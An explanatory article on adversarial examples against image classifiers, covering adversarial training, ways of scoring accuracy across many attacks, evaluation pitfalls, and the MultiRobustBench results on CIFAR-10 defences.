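# Do defences against adversarial examples beat random guessing across many attacks?

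## What are adversarial attacks, and how does adversarial training resist them?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which learn by adjusting many numbers, called weights, until their answers match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. They do very well on ordinary pictures, but small, deliberate changes to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a good classifier give a wrong answer. A picture altered in this way is an *adversarial example*, and a method for finding such pictures is an *adversarial attack*. Classifiers that detect malware or fraud, or help to steer cars, have the same weakness, and someone may gain from their wrong answers.

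The main defence is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer on the altered pictures. This works, up to a point, against the kind of change used in training, but attackers can pick other kinds. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ran 180 attacks against 16 defended classifiers and reported that all 16 did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

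### A panda and a gibbon

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's many categories, labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon". Surveys of the field still use the picture, including *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The noise changed each colour value by 0.007 on the network's scale. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and 0.007 corresponds to the last bit of that number, so the change is about the smallest the file can hold.

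Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple calculation to explain how small changes to an input can have a large effect on a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε moves it up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with n, even though no single value moves by more than ε. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each has 3,072 values, and moving every one of them by 8/255 of its range shifts the score by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the changes it makes to the score mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued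 that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

The fast gradient sign method uses the network's *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives the direction to change each colour value to make the output worse. The attacker changes every value by ε in its direction, in a single step.

### What an attacker may change

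Training or testing a model against small changes requires a definition of "small". For each input x, researchers define a *perturbation set* C(x), which contains every altered version of x that the attacker may use. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe this set by an attack type (the family of changes allowed) and an attack strength ε (the limit on their size). The ideal attack picks the member of C(x) with the highest loss. Nobody can find it exactly for a large network, so practical attacks search for a good approximation.

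Three common types of attack add noise to an image by changing each colour value separately. They differ only in how they measure the size of the change. ℓ∞ attacks limit the largest change to any single value. ℓ2 attacks limit the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ℓ1 attacks limit the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can use the whole allowance on a handful of pixels.

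Spatial attacks move pixels instead of changing their colours. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, started from the observation that shifting a whole picture by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance, although the two pictures look the same to a person. Their attack, StAdv, searches for a tiny displacement for each pixel and penalises neighbouring pixels for moving in different directions, so the picture bends smoothly. When they showed people an original and its attacked copy side by side, people picked the copy as more realistic 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The elastic attack of Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, is similar. It starts from a rough field of displacements, limits their size directly with ε, and blurs the field to make it smooth.

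*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces ReColor, an attack that changes an image's colours. All pixels of one colour become the same new colour, and similar colours must shift in similar ways. People overlook a uniform shift more easily than speckle, so ReColor can change colours more than noise could without people noticing.

JPEG attacks, also from Kang and colleagues, add noise to an image's JPEG encoding, which represents each small patch as a mixture of wave patterns. The attacker changes the strengths of those patterns, within an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ limit, and converts the result back into pixels.

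The broadest of the recurring types limits changes using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. LPIPS is computed by passing the original and altered pictures through a trained network and measuring the distance between the network's internal activations. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built attacks that may make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance under ε. They also compared LPIPS with human judgements of how visible various attacks were, and found that the two agreed well.

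Much of the research on these attacks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten equally common classes such as airplanes and birds. A blind guess is therefore right one time in ten. Certain strengths have become customary on it, and Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use the usual four:

- ℓ∞ noise at 8/255, so that each colour value may move by 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255;
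- ℓ2 noise at 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1;
- StAdv at 0.05;
- ReColor at 0.06, which allows six points of lightness on a scale of 100.

These numbers are in different units, so they can't be meaningfully compared across types. In the paper by Xiao and colleagues, the StAdv figure of 0.05 was the weight on the smoothness penalty, and there was no hard limit on how far a pixel could move. Later papers use 0.05 as such a limit.

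Even the two sets that look most alike each contain changes that the other excludes. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker move one colour value by half its full range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. The ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker move all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. So a model could in principle resist every change in one set and still fail against some changes in the other.

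### Training on the worst case

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. An undefended CIFAR-10 network tested by Laidlaw and Feizi had 92.2% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ noise at 8/255.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that objective:

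$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{x' \in C(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here y is the correct label of x and L is the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed version of x with the highest loss under the current weights. The defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep even that loss low. If the defender could bring this quantity close to zero, almost no change within C(x) would fool the model, but changes outside C(x) still might.

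For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues used *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which repeats the fast gradient sign step in smaller pieces. (Despite the name it climbs, since the attacker wants the loss to go up.) For ℓ∞ noise each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{C(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The attacker moves every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed set. For ℓ∞ noise, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original.

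In each training step on CIFAR-10, the algorithm attacked a batch of pictures, then changed the weights once to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures. To attack a picture, it started from a random point within 8 of the original (on the 0–255 pixel scale) and ran seven rounds of PGD with α = 2. The next training step needed new attacks because the weights had changed.

Adversarial training treats the attacked picture as fixed while updating the weights, even though the best attack depends on those weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima, but neural networks satisfy neither condition. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, and found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures, and the final losses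 clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst change in the ℓ∞ set, though it cannot rule out a rare and much worse change that gradients do not lead to.

The protection from adversarial training depends on how the training examples are found. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues had a network that misread 89.4% of attacked digits. Training on fast-gradient-sign examples cut that to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. But a weak search gives little protection against stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that, when larger perturbations were allowed, networks trained on the one-step attack learned to handle that attack's particular output and had no resistance to PGD.

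Adversarial training takes more computing time because each round of PGD needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more. With seven rounds, a training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. Accuracy on unaltered images also falls. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Adversarial training also needs a large network. Small ones trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer to every picture.

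In exchange, that 87.3% model kept 45.8% robust accuracy against the strongest ℓ∞ attack in their tests, a PGD search of 20 rounds. It scored 50.0% against seven rounds and 56.1% against the single-step method. All three tests used the same model and perturbation set, so only the quality of the search differed. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound, because a better search can find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed.

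### One type at a time

Most of this work has been on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 noise, usually only one of them at one strength. Defenders would like to resist every change that a person would not notice, but, as Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi point out, nobody has a precise mathematical description of human perception. A noise limit is a crude but sensible substitute because it can be defined precisely. Mądry and colleagues chose ℓ∞ noise for this reason and left richer notions of similarity to later work.

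Noise limits are also easy to work with. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best small step follows the sign of the gradient, and the projection is just clipping. Both the step and the projection are hard to compute under an LPIPS limit, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximated them. Training against more types of attack also takes longer. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues needed 8.7 hours to train a CIFAR-10 model on ℓ2 attacks alone, and 61 hours to train one from scratch on the worst of four attacks for each picture.

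Testing conventions pushed the same way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, says that anyone attacking a published defence should stay within the limits its designers state. If they claim resistance to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a fair refutation has to use ℓ2 changes smaller than 1.5. The rule is reasonable, since only changes within the stated limits can disprove the claim. But it also means that the standard test of an ℓ∞ defence is an ℓ∞ attack, and a good score can be mistaken for general robustness.

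A real attacker does not have to follow such a rule. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers that learned from the previous generation of ads. These advertisers have no reason to stay inside an ℓ∞ limit or to use a method that the blocker's makers already know. Dai and colleagues argue more generally in their position paper that the space of possible changes is much larger than any one defence covers, so an attacker can switch to a type of change that the defence leaves out.

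Switching attacks can help an attacker a great deal, though how much depends on the model and the attack. The ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model of Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues had an accuracy of 91.17% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% under ℓ2 attacks at the usual strength, and to 2.08% under StAdv at 0.05, an attack absent from its training. The StAdv result is about a fifth of what random guessing would score.

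## How is accuracy over a set of attacks measured, and where does guessing stand?

The ℓ2-trained model scored 69.7% under ℓ2 noise and 2.08% under StAdv, so whether it beats random guessing depends on how one combines the two numbers. Their mean is about 36%, well above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. Taking the lower number instead puts the model far below guessing. A third option is to count only the images that the model gets right under both attacks. We can't calculate that accuracy from the two percentages alone, but it must be between 0% and 2.08%.

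### Average, worst-attack and union accuracy

Take a classifier, n test images and a set A of m attacks. Let c(x, a) be 1 if the classifier still labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} c(x,a)$$

$$\text{worst-attack accuracy} = \min_{a \in A}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} c(x,a)$$

$$\text{union accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\;\min_{a \in A} c(x,a)$$

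Worst-attack accuracy and union accuracy both take a mean over images and a minimum over attacks, but in opposite order. Worst-attack accuracy takes the mean first, so it is the accuracy under the single most damaging attack, used on every image. Union accuracy takes the minimum first, for each image, so an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set.

For any classifier and any set of attacks, union accuracy ≤ worst-attack accuracy ≤ average accuracy. Union accuracy counts only the images that the classifier gets right under every attack, so it can't exceed the accuracy under the worst one. That accuracy is the lowest of the set, so it can't exceed the average.

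Suppose a test set has ten images, one from each of ten classes. Attack A fools the classifier on images 1 to 4, attack B on images 4 to 8, and attack C on images 7 to 10. Robust accuracy is then 60%, 50% and 60%, so average accuracy is 56.7% and worst-attack accuracy is 50%. But the classifier gets every image wrong under at least one attack, so its union accuracy is 0%. A constant classifier that answers "airplane" to everything gets the airplane right and the other nine images wrong whatever the attacker does, so it scores 10% on all three measures. The trained classifier therefore scores higher than the constant one on average and worst-attack accuracy, but lower on union accuracy.

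If all the attacks break the same images, union accuracy equals worst-attack accuracy. If they break different images, union accuracy is lower because the failures add up. The combined error rate can't exceed the sum of the attacks' error rates. In the example that sum is 130%, so together the attacks could break all ten images. Three attacks with error rates of 20% each would leave a union accuracy of at least 40%.

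Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the average and union measures in terms of errors. They find that the average shows trade-offs between attack types most clearly, but prefer the union for security, where the attacker picks whichever attack works on each input. They call their union measure "max" error, but Dai and colleagues use "max" for worst-attack error.

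The testing guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends union accuracy, and adds that accuracy under the worst single attack is often very close to it in practice. That is plausible when the attacks search the same perturbation set in different ways, since they will mostly succeed on the same images. We have less reason to expect this when the attacks are of different types, and on at least one real model the two measures give different results.

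A larger attack strength, ε, allows every change that a smaller one allows, so in principle an image that survives an attack at the largest ε also survives it at every smaller ε. The 180 attacks of Dai and colleagues are nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Union accuracy over all 180 is therefore the same as union accuracy over the nine types at their top strengths, and worst-attack accuracy is the lowest of those nine results. Adding weaker attacks raises the average but doesn't change either worst-case measure. Raising the top strength can lower them but not raise them, so anyone who reports a worst case has to justify the largest ε they chose.

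Even union accuracy could be stricter, since it assumes that the attacker uses one attack type per image, at full strength. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who mixes types, for example by using half the allowance for noise and half for a small rotation. This attacker could still put the whole allowance into one type, so accuracy under mixing can't be higher than union accuracy, and it may be lower. Union accuracy is also a mean over images. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

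### Why a trained model can do worse than a guess

A trained model can score lower than someone who guesses without looking at the picture, because the attacker knows the right answer and works against it. Suppose a model tells cats from dogs with 95% accuracy, and an attacker can push any picture across the model's boundary. Under attack, the model calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, so it scores 0%, where a coin flip would score 50%. Its answers still depend on what is in the picture, and swapping them would give a perfect score until the attacker noticed and pushed the other way. An attacker may be able to change the answer of any model that uses the picture, but not that of the constant classifier, which gives the same answer for every picture.

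Two CIFAR-10 classifiers tested in *TARO* (2026) scored 0.0% under an attack called DiffBreak. Both use *diffusion purification*, a defence that tries to remove the attacker's changes by adding random noise to a picture and having an image-generating network clean it up before classification. DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes that the cleaning step has trouble removing.

With K equally common classes, the constant classifier has a union accuracy of 1/K whatever attacks are in the set, so the best possible defence can't score lower. If the attacks are strong enough, no classifier can exceed 1/K. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 on colour values from 0 to 1, which lets the attacker turn any picture solid grey. Any classifier gives the grey picture a single label, so under attack it can be right only on images with that label, which make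 up 1/K of the test set.

"Random guessing" suggests drawing a new label for each attack, which gives much lower union accuracy than a constant classifier when there are several attacks. With K classes, the chance of guessing right under all m attacks is (1/K)^m. For ten classes, that is 0.1% with three attacks and 10⁻¹⁸⁰ with 180. The random guesser's expected average accuracy is still 10%, and its expected worst-attack accuracy is slightly lower because that measure takes the lowest accuracy across the attacks. With 180 attacks on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the lowest would be a little over 9%. The constant classifier is the proper baseline because it reaches the chance level on average, worst-attack and union accuracy without depending on luck.

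Randomised defences have the same weakness as the guesser. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If a randomised classifier labels the picture correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, the probability of a hundred correct answers in a row is 37%. The paper calls this effect the Nag Factor. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repetition doesn't help the attacker.

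They tested it on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. For each CIFAR-10 test picture they classified 100,000 noisy copies, grouped the results into votes of various sizes, and worked out how often a vote went wrong. Then they fixed the random seed so that every query used the same noise. With the seed fixed, accuracy stayed the same however often the attacker tried. With fresh noise for each query, accuracy fell with each extra try, even with the 100 copies per vote that the defence's designers had used.

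The chance level also depends on the number of classes. It is 10% with ten classes, 1% with 100, and 0.1% with the 1,000 classes of the full ImageNet task, so beating it can mean very little. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), an ImageNet model trained against ℓ∞ noise kept 1.0% accuracy under ℓ2 noise of size 3.0. That was ten pictures out of a thousand, or ten times the chance level. A CIFAR-10 model, also trained against ℓ∞ noise, kept 4.4% under ℓ1 noise of size 12, which is less than half the chance level. Few people would call either model robust to the attack it faced, but only the CIFAR-10 model did worse than guessing.

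### Comparing a model with specialists

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, and a raw accuracy takes no account of this. Dai and colleagues make the point with an extreme case. If even the best possible defence against one attack does no better than guessing, then every model's union accuracy is stuck at or below the chance level, however well the model handles everything else. Average accuracy suffers from the same bias to a lesser degree. Their remedy is to divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a specialist model, meaning one adversarially trained on that attack alone. Write acc(h, a) for the robust accuracy of model h under attack a, and acc*(a) for the specialist's. The *competitiveness ratio* (CR) then comes in an average and a minimum form:

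$$\mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{avg}}(h) = 100 \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,a)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(a)}$$

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\min}(h) = 100 \times \min_{a \in A}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,a)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(a)}$$

In theory, acc*(a) is the best accuracy that any model of the kind under study could reach on attack a. That number is unknown, so Dai and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks (a small standard design) on each attack and used their mean accuracy instead. A larger network can therefore score above 100. They also counted the unattacked test set as a 181st "attack" and used ordinarily trained networks to estimate its acc*.

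Suppose that in the ten-image example the specialists for attacks A, B and C score 80%, 50% and 90%. The classifier's ratios are then 75, 100 and 66.7. Attack B does the most damage, but the classifier does best on B once difficulty is taken into account, because it matches the specialist's 50%. The minimum ratio comes from attack C.

| Measure | Trained classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
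| Average accuracy | 56.7% | 10% |
| Worst-attack accuracy | 50% | 10% |
| Union accuracy | 0% | 10% |
| Average CR | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| Minimum CR | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| CR-max | 100 | 20 |

Dividing by the specialist's accuracy does not fully remove the bias. If an attack is so strong that the specialist scores only 10% on CIFAR-10, a model that also scores 10% gets a ratio of 100, as Dai and colleagues intend. But a model that scores zero still gets a ratio of zero, and strong attacks tend to reduce models that respond to their input to zero accuracy. One such attack can therefore still determine the minimum ratio, just as it determines union accuracy. The average ratio is less affected, because a single attack out of 181 can lower it by at most about half a point. However, the average can favour guessing, because a constant classifier gets a ratio of 100 on every attack that reduces the specialist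 to guessing. Adding such attacks to the set would raise the constant classifier's average.

One way to avoid this problem is to leave out attacks that no defence can resist. Kang and colleagues, who compared defences with a specialist four years earlier, stopped raising an attack's strength at about the point where the specialist's accuracy fell below 25%, or sooner if the images began to confuse people. Much of their work used 100 ImageNet classes, where 25% is still far above chance. Dai and colleagues instead fixed a range of strengths for each attack type.

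On CIFAR-10, a minimum ratio below 10 proves that a model's worst-attack accuracy is below chance. This is because no specialist scores more than 100%, so a model's accuracy under an attack can't be higher than its ratio for that attack. The very low minimum ratios on the benchmark therefore support the claim about random guessing. A model can also be below chance with a minimum ratio above 10. For example, a model with 8% accuracy where the specialist has 40% has a ratio of 20.

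Dai and colleagues describe two variants that combine the accuracies first and divide afterwards. CR-exp divides the model's average accuracy by the specialists' average accuracy. CR-max divides the model's lowest accuracy by the lowest specialist accuracy:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\max}(h) = 100 \times \frac{\min_{a}\mathrm{acc}(h,a)}{\min_{a}\mathrm{acc}^*(a)}$$

The two minima in CR-max may come from different attacks. Because the denominator is the smallest available, CR-max is never lower than the minimum CR and can be much higher. In the ten-image example, it is a perfect 100. The same three models led the benchmark on both measures, but in reverse order.

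The measure that Kang and colleagues had proposed, mUAR (mean unforeseen attack robustness), works one attack type at a time. For each type they add up the model's accuracies at six strengths and divide by the sum of the specialists' accuracies:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(h, a) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}(h, a, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}^*(a, \varepsilon_k)}$$

mUAR is the mean of these scores over six attack types: ℓ1 noise, elastic, JPEG, and artificial fog, snow and striped patterns. None of the six should appear in training, though other attacks may. The specialist here is whichever model, out of several trained at different strengths, does best at the strength in question.

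Dai and colleagues object that mUAR gives all attack types equal weight and so remains biased by their difficulty. This objection is hard to follow, since the average CR also gives the nine noise, colour and spatial types equal weight. In practice, the two measures differ in how they combine settings within a type. UAR adds the accuracies before dividing, which gives more weight to weak settings, where specialists score high. Suppose the specialists score 90% at a weak setting and 20% at a strong one, and a model scores 81% and 2%. Its UAR over the two settings is 75, while the average of its two ratios is 50. The average CR therefore gives lower scores than UAR to models whose accuracy falls quickly as attacks grow stronger.

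The *stability constant* measures something else: how abruptly a model's accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. Dai and colleagues take the specialist's error rate, s(a), as the difficulty of attack a. They compare every attack a that the model trained on with every attack b in the test set whose difficulty is within α = 3 percentage points:

$$L_{\alpha}(h) = \max_{\substack{a \in A_{\mathrm{train}},\; b \in A \\ 0 < |s(a)-s(b)| \le \alpha}} \frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,a) - \mathrm{acc}(h,b)|}{|s(a) - s(b)|}$$

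A low value means that attacks about as hard as those in training do about as much damage. This is desirable, but the number is hard to interpret. If two attacks are almost equally hard, the denominator is tiny, so a single pair can produce a very large constant. A classifier that always predicts the same class also gets a perfect score of zero, because its accuracy never changes.

### How far a measured accuracy can be trusted

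All these formulas assume that the tester knows whether an image survives an attack, but a weak search for adversarial examples can make a defence look much more robust than it is. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion-purified ImageNet classifier scored 69.0% on 100 images under one attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, slightly above its accuracy on the unaltered images. A different attack had already reduced the same kind of defence to about 42% with half that limit.

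Standard test suites give only upper bounds on accuracy under attack, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) acknowledges of its own results. If a deterministic model scores below chance on a set of test images, no later attack can raise that score, because the adversarial examples already found will still fool it. If it scores above chance, a better attack might still push it below. The competitiveness ratio is less certain because the model's accuracy and the specialist's are both estimates. A better attack could lower either or both, and a better specialist would lower the ratio.

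A firm result above chance requires a *certificate*, a proof that no change within a stated perturbation set alters the classifier's answer on a given image. The share of test images that the model labels correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so the true figure lies between certified accuracy and accuracy measured under attack. For several attack types, an image counts towards certified union accuracy only if it has a proof for each. An adversarial example inside a certified set means the certificate is faulty, and the November 2026 work on auditing treats the search for such contradictions as one purpose of an audit. Certificates cover only the images examined and don't guarantee robustness on new ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also reported in 2019 that the best uncertified defences often appeared vastly more robust than anything that could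 be proved.

Attacks can fail even when adversarial examples exist, most commonly because of *gradient masking*. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Some defences flatten or scramble that gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so the search misses them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists several warning signs: one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, methods that don't use gradients beat methods that do, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, or a larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful.

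The designers of a defence called AI-Guardian missed a sign of this sort. They claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by 2.0. That lets an attacker replace any picture with any other, so such a low success rate could only mean that the attacks weren't working. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a better attack that reduced accuracy to 0% with changes of 0.25.

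Adversarial training can produce gradient masking by itself. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on MNIST digits against gradient-based ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. It learned to resist ℓ∞ noise and seemed to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise as well, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%. The network had learned to make the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training fail to find adversarial examples, which is easier than learning to resist the noise itself. Anyone who tests a model against many attack types has to check for masking in each type separately.

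AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, became the standard remedy for weak testing. It runs four searches in sequence: two versions of projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes, a method that looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and a random search called Square that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four, so this measures union accuracy over search methods within one perturbation set. Dai and colleagues used only two gradient-based searches from the package, to save time. They also accepted only deterministic models with usable gradients, because their tests could be inaccurate for other models.

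Randomised defences show why that restriction is sensible. DiffPure, an early diffusion purifier, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ noise at 8/255. The attack in that test only approximated the gradient, because computing it exactly means going back through every cleaning step, which seemed to need too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, made exact gradients feasible by saving the intermediate images and recomputing each step on the way back. They measured 42.75% robust accuracy for this type of defence.

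Du and colleagues also found a case where measured accuracy was too low. An attacker who tries many altered pictures against a randomised defence will sometimes find one that the defence misclassifies only because of an unlucky draw of noise, and a tester who stops there counts the defence as broken. The reported accuracy under an earlier attack on the same type of defence was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and averaged the model's output over 50 fresh draws for each picture, accuracy was 61.57%. So a randomised model's measured accuracy under attack isn't automatically an upper bound on its true accuracy.

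An attack that succeeds by luck should count if the attacker may retry without penalty, as in the Nag Factor, but not if the test is meant to measure how the model answers on average. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests.

The newest approach to testing does not fix ε in advance. Scionis and colleagues use *minimum-norm attacks*, which look for the smallest change that makes the model err on a given image. They run a pool of these attacks and record, for each image x, the size d(x) of the smallest successful change any of them found. Robust accuracy at strength ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε, so one set of runs gives a curve across all values of ε. They call the curve for the full pool the *attack frontier*, and it is again a union accuracy over search methods.

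Running the full pool takes a lot of computation, so they build smaller ensembles step by step, each time giving more computation to the attack that improves the result most per unit of computation. They chose the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With a limit of 12,000 passes through the network, the ensembles came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack did on all 13 models for ℓ1 noise, on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞.

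At the usual attack strengths, the new ensemble's gains over AutoAttack varied. On one ImageNet model, it cut accuracy under ℓ2 noise from AutoAttack's 20.3% to 15.5%. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ noise at 8/255, the two methods differed by at most half a percentage point on each of 20 models, which is good evidence that AutoAttack's figures there are close to the lowest that gradient-based attacks can achieve. The ranking of the models was much less stable, with 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moving at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking as ε varied under ℓ2 noise.

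The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so a model that masks its gradients could still appear more robust than it is. The pool also covers only noise, measured by ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts how many values change. Drawing the same kind of frontier for spatial and colour attacks would require separate pools.

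## What did the benchmark of 180 attacks find?

MultiRobustBench is a public benchmark that tests classifiers against noise, colour and spatial attacks. Dai and colleagues built it from nine attack types: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, the spatial attacks StAdv and elastic, ReColor, JPEG noise under an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ limit, and changes within an LPIPS limit. Each type has 20 evenly spaced strengths, and they ran all 180 attacks on 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers. The best classifier averaged about two thirds of a specialist's accuracy. Every classifier had at most about a thirtieth of a specialist's accuracy on its worst attack.

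Dai and colleagues had 2,880 combinations of 16 models and 180 attacks to test, so they used a binary search to save time. For each picture and attack type, they tried one strength, then a lower one if the attack had worked or a higher one if it had failed, until they found the lowest strength that fooled the model. With 20 strengths, this takes at most five attacks per picture. As in the tests by Scionis and colleagues, these lowest strengths give a whole curve of accuracy against strength.

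### What the 16 models had trained on

All 16 models get their robustness from training. Eight trained on a single type of noise, four on ℓ2 and four on ℓ∞. In each group of four, one model used the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and one used TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean pictures against stability under attack. The third added synthetic pictures to the training data. The fourth used variation regularisation, which penalises a model for giving different outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), which shares three authors with the benchmark, introduced that method.

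Five more models were trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise together, and two were trained on LPIPS-limited changes, one of them with variation regularisation. The last model used manifold regularisation, which involves no attacks. It adds random noise to the training pictures and penalises the network if the noise changes its internal activations much.

The leaderboard reports how much of the test each model had seen in training. A test condition counts as seen if training included the same type of attack at equal or greater strength. The 181 test conditions include the unaltered test set.

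| Trained on | Models | Conditions seen, of 181 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise at 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| ℓ∞ noise at 8/255 | 4 | 7 |
| ℓ1 noise at 7.8, ℓ2 at 0.5 and ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 5 | 16 |
| LPIPS-limited changes at 1 | 2 | 21 |
| No attack | 1 | 1 |

Even the two LPIPS-trained models had trained on attacks that made up only 11.6% of the test. None of the 16 models had trained on elastic, StAdv, ReColor or JPEG attacks.

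Dai and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch with *knowledge sets*. A defender's knowledge set contains the attacks that the training method may use information about. The defender has full knowledge if this set matches the attacks in the test, partial knowledge if the two overlap but differ, and no knowledge if they share no attacks. For example, a defender who prepares for invisible noise has no knowledge of an attacker who pastes a visible patch onto the picture. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classifiers, because attackers can always reuse known attacks but will also invent new ones.

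The distinction between full and partial knowledge matters for the five models trained on three types of noise. Their designers meant them for full knowledge and tested them on the same three types. On the benchmark, they have only partial knowledge, like nearly all the other models. The results therefore mostly show how models do against unforeseen attacks, and don't show how well a model trained on all nine types would do.

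### How a ratio of 3.30 means worse than guessing

Dai and colleagues rank the models twice, once by average competitiveness ratio and once by minimum ratio. The top three in each ranking are:

| Ranking | Model | Clean accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | Three types of noise, extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | ℓ2 noise, a million synthetic pictures | 91.79% | 65.44 |
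| Average, 3rd | Three types of noise, no extra data | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Minimum, 1st | LPIPS, with variation regularisation | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Minimum, 2nd | LPIPS | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Minimum, 3rd | Manifold regularisation, no attacks | 72.14% | 2.47 |

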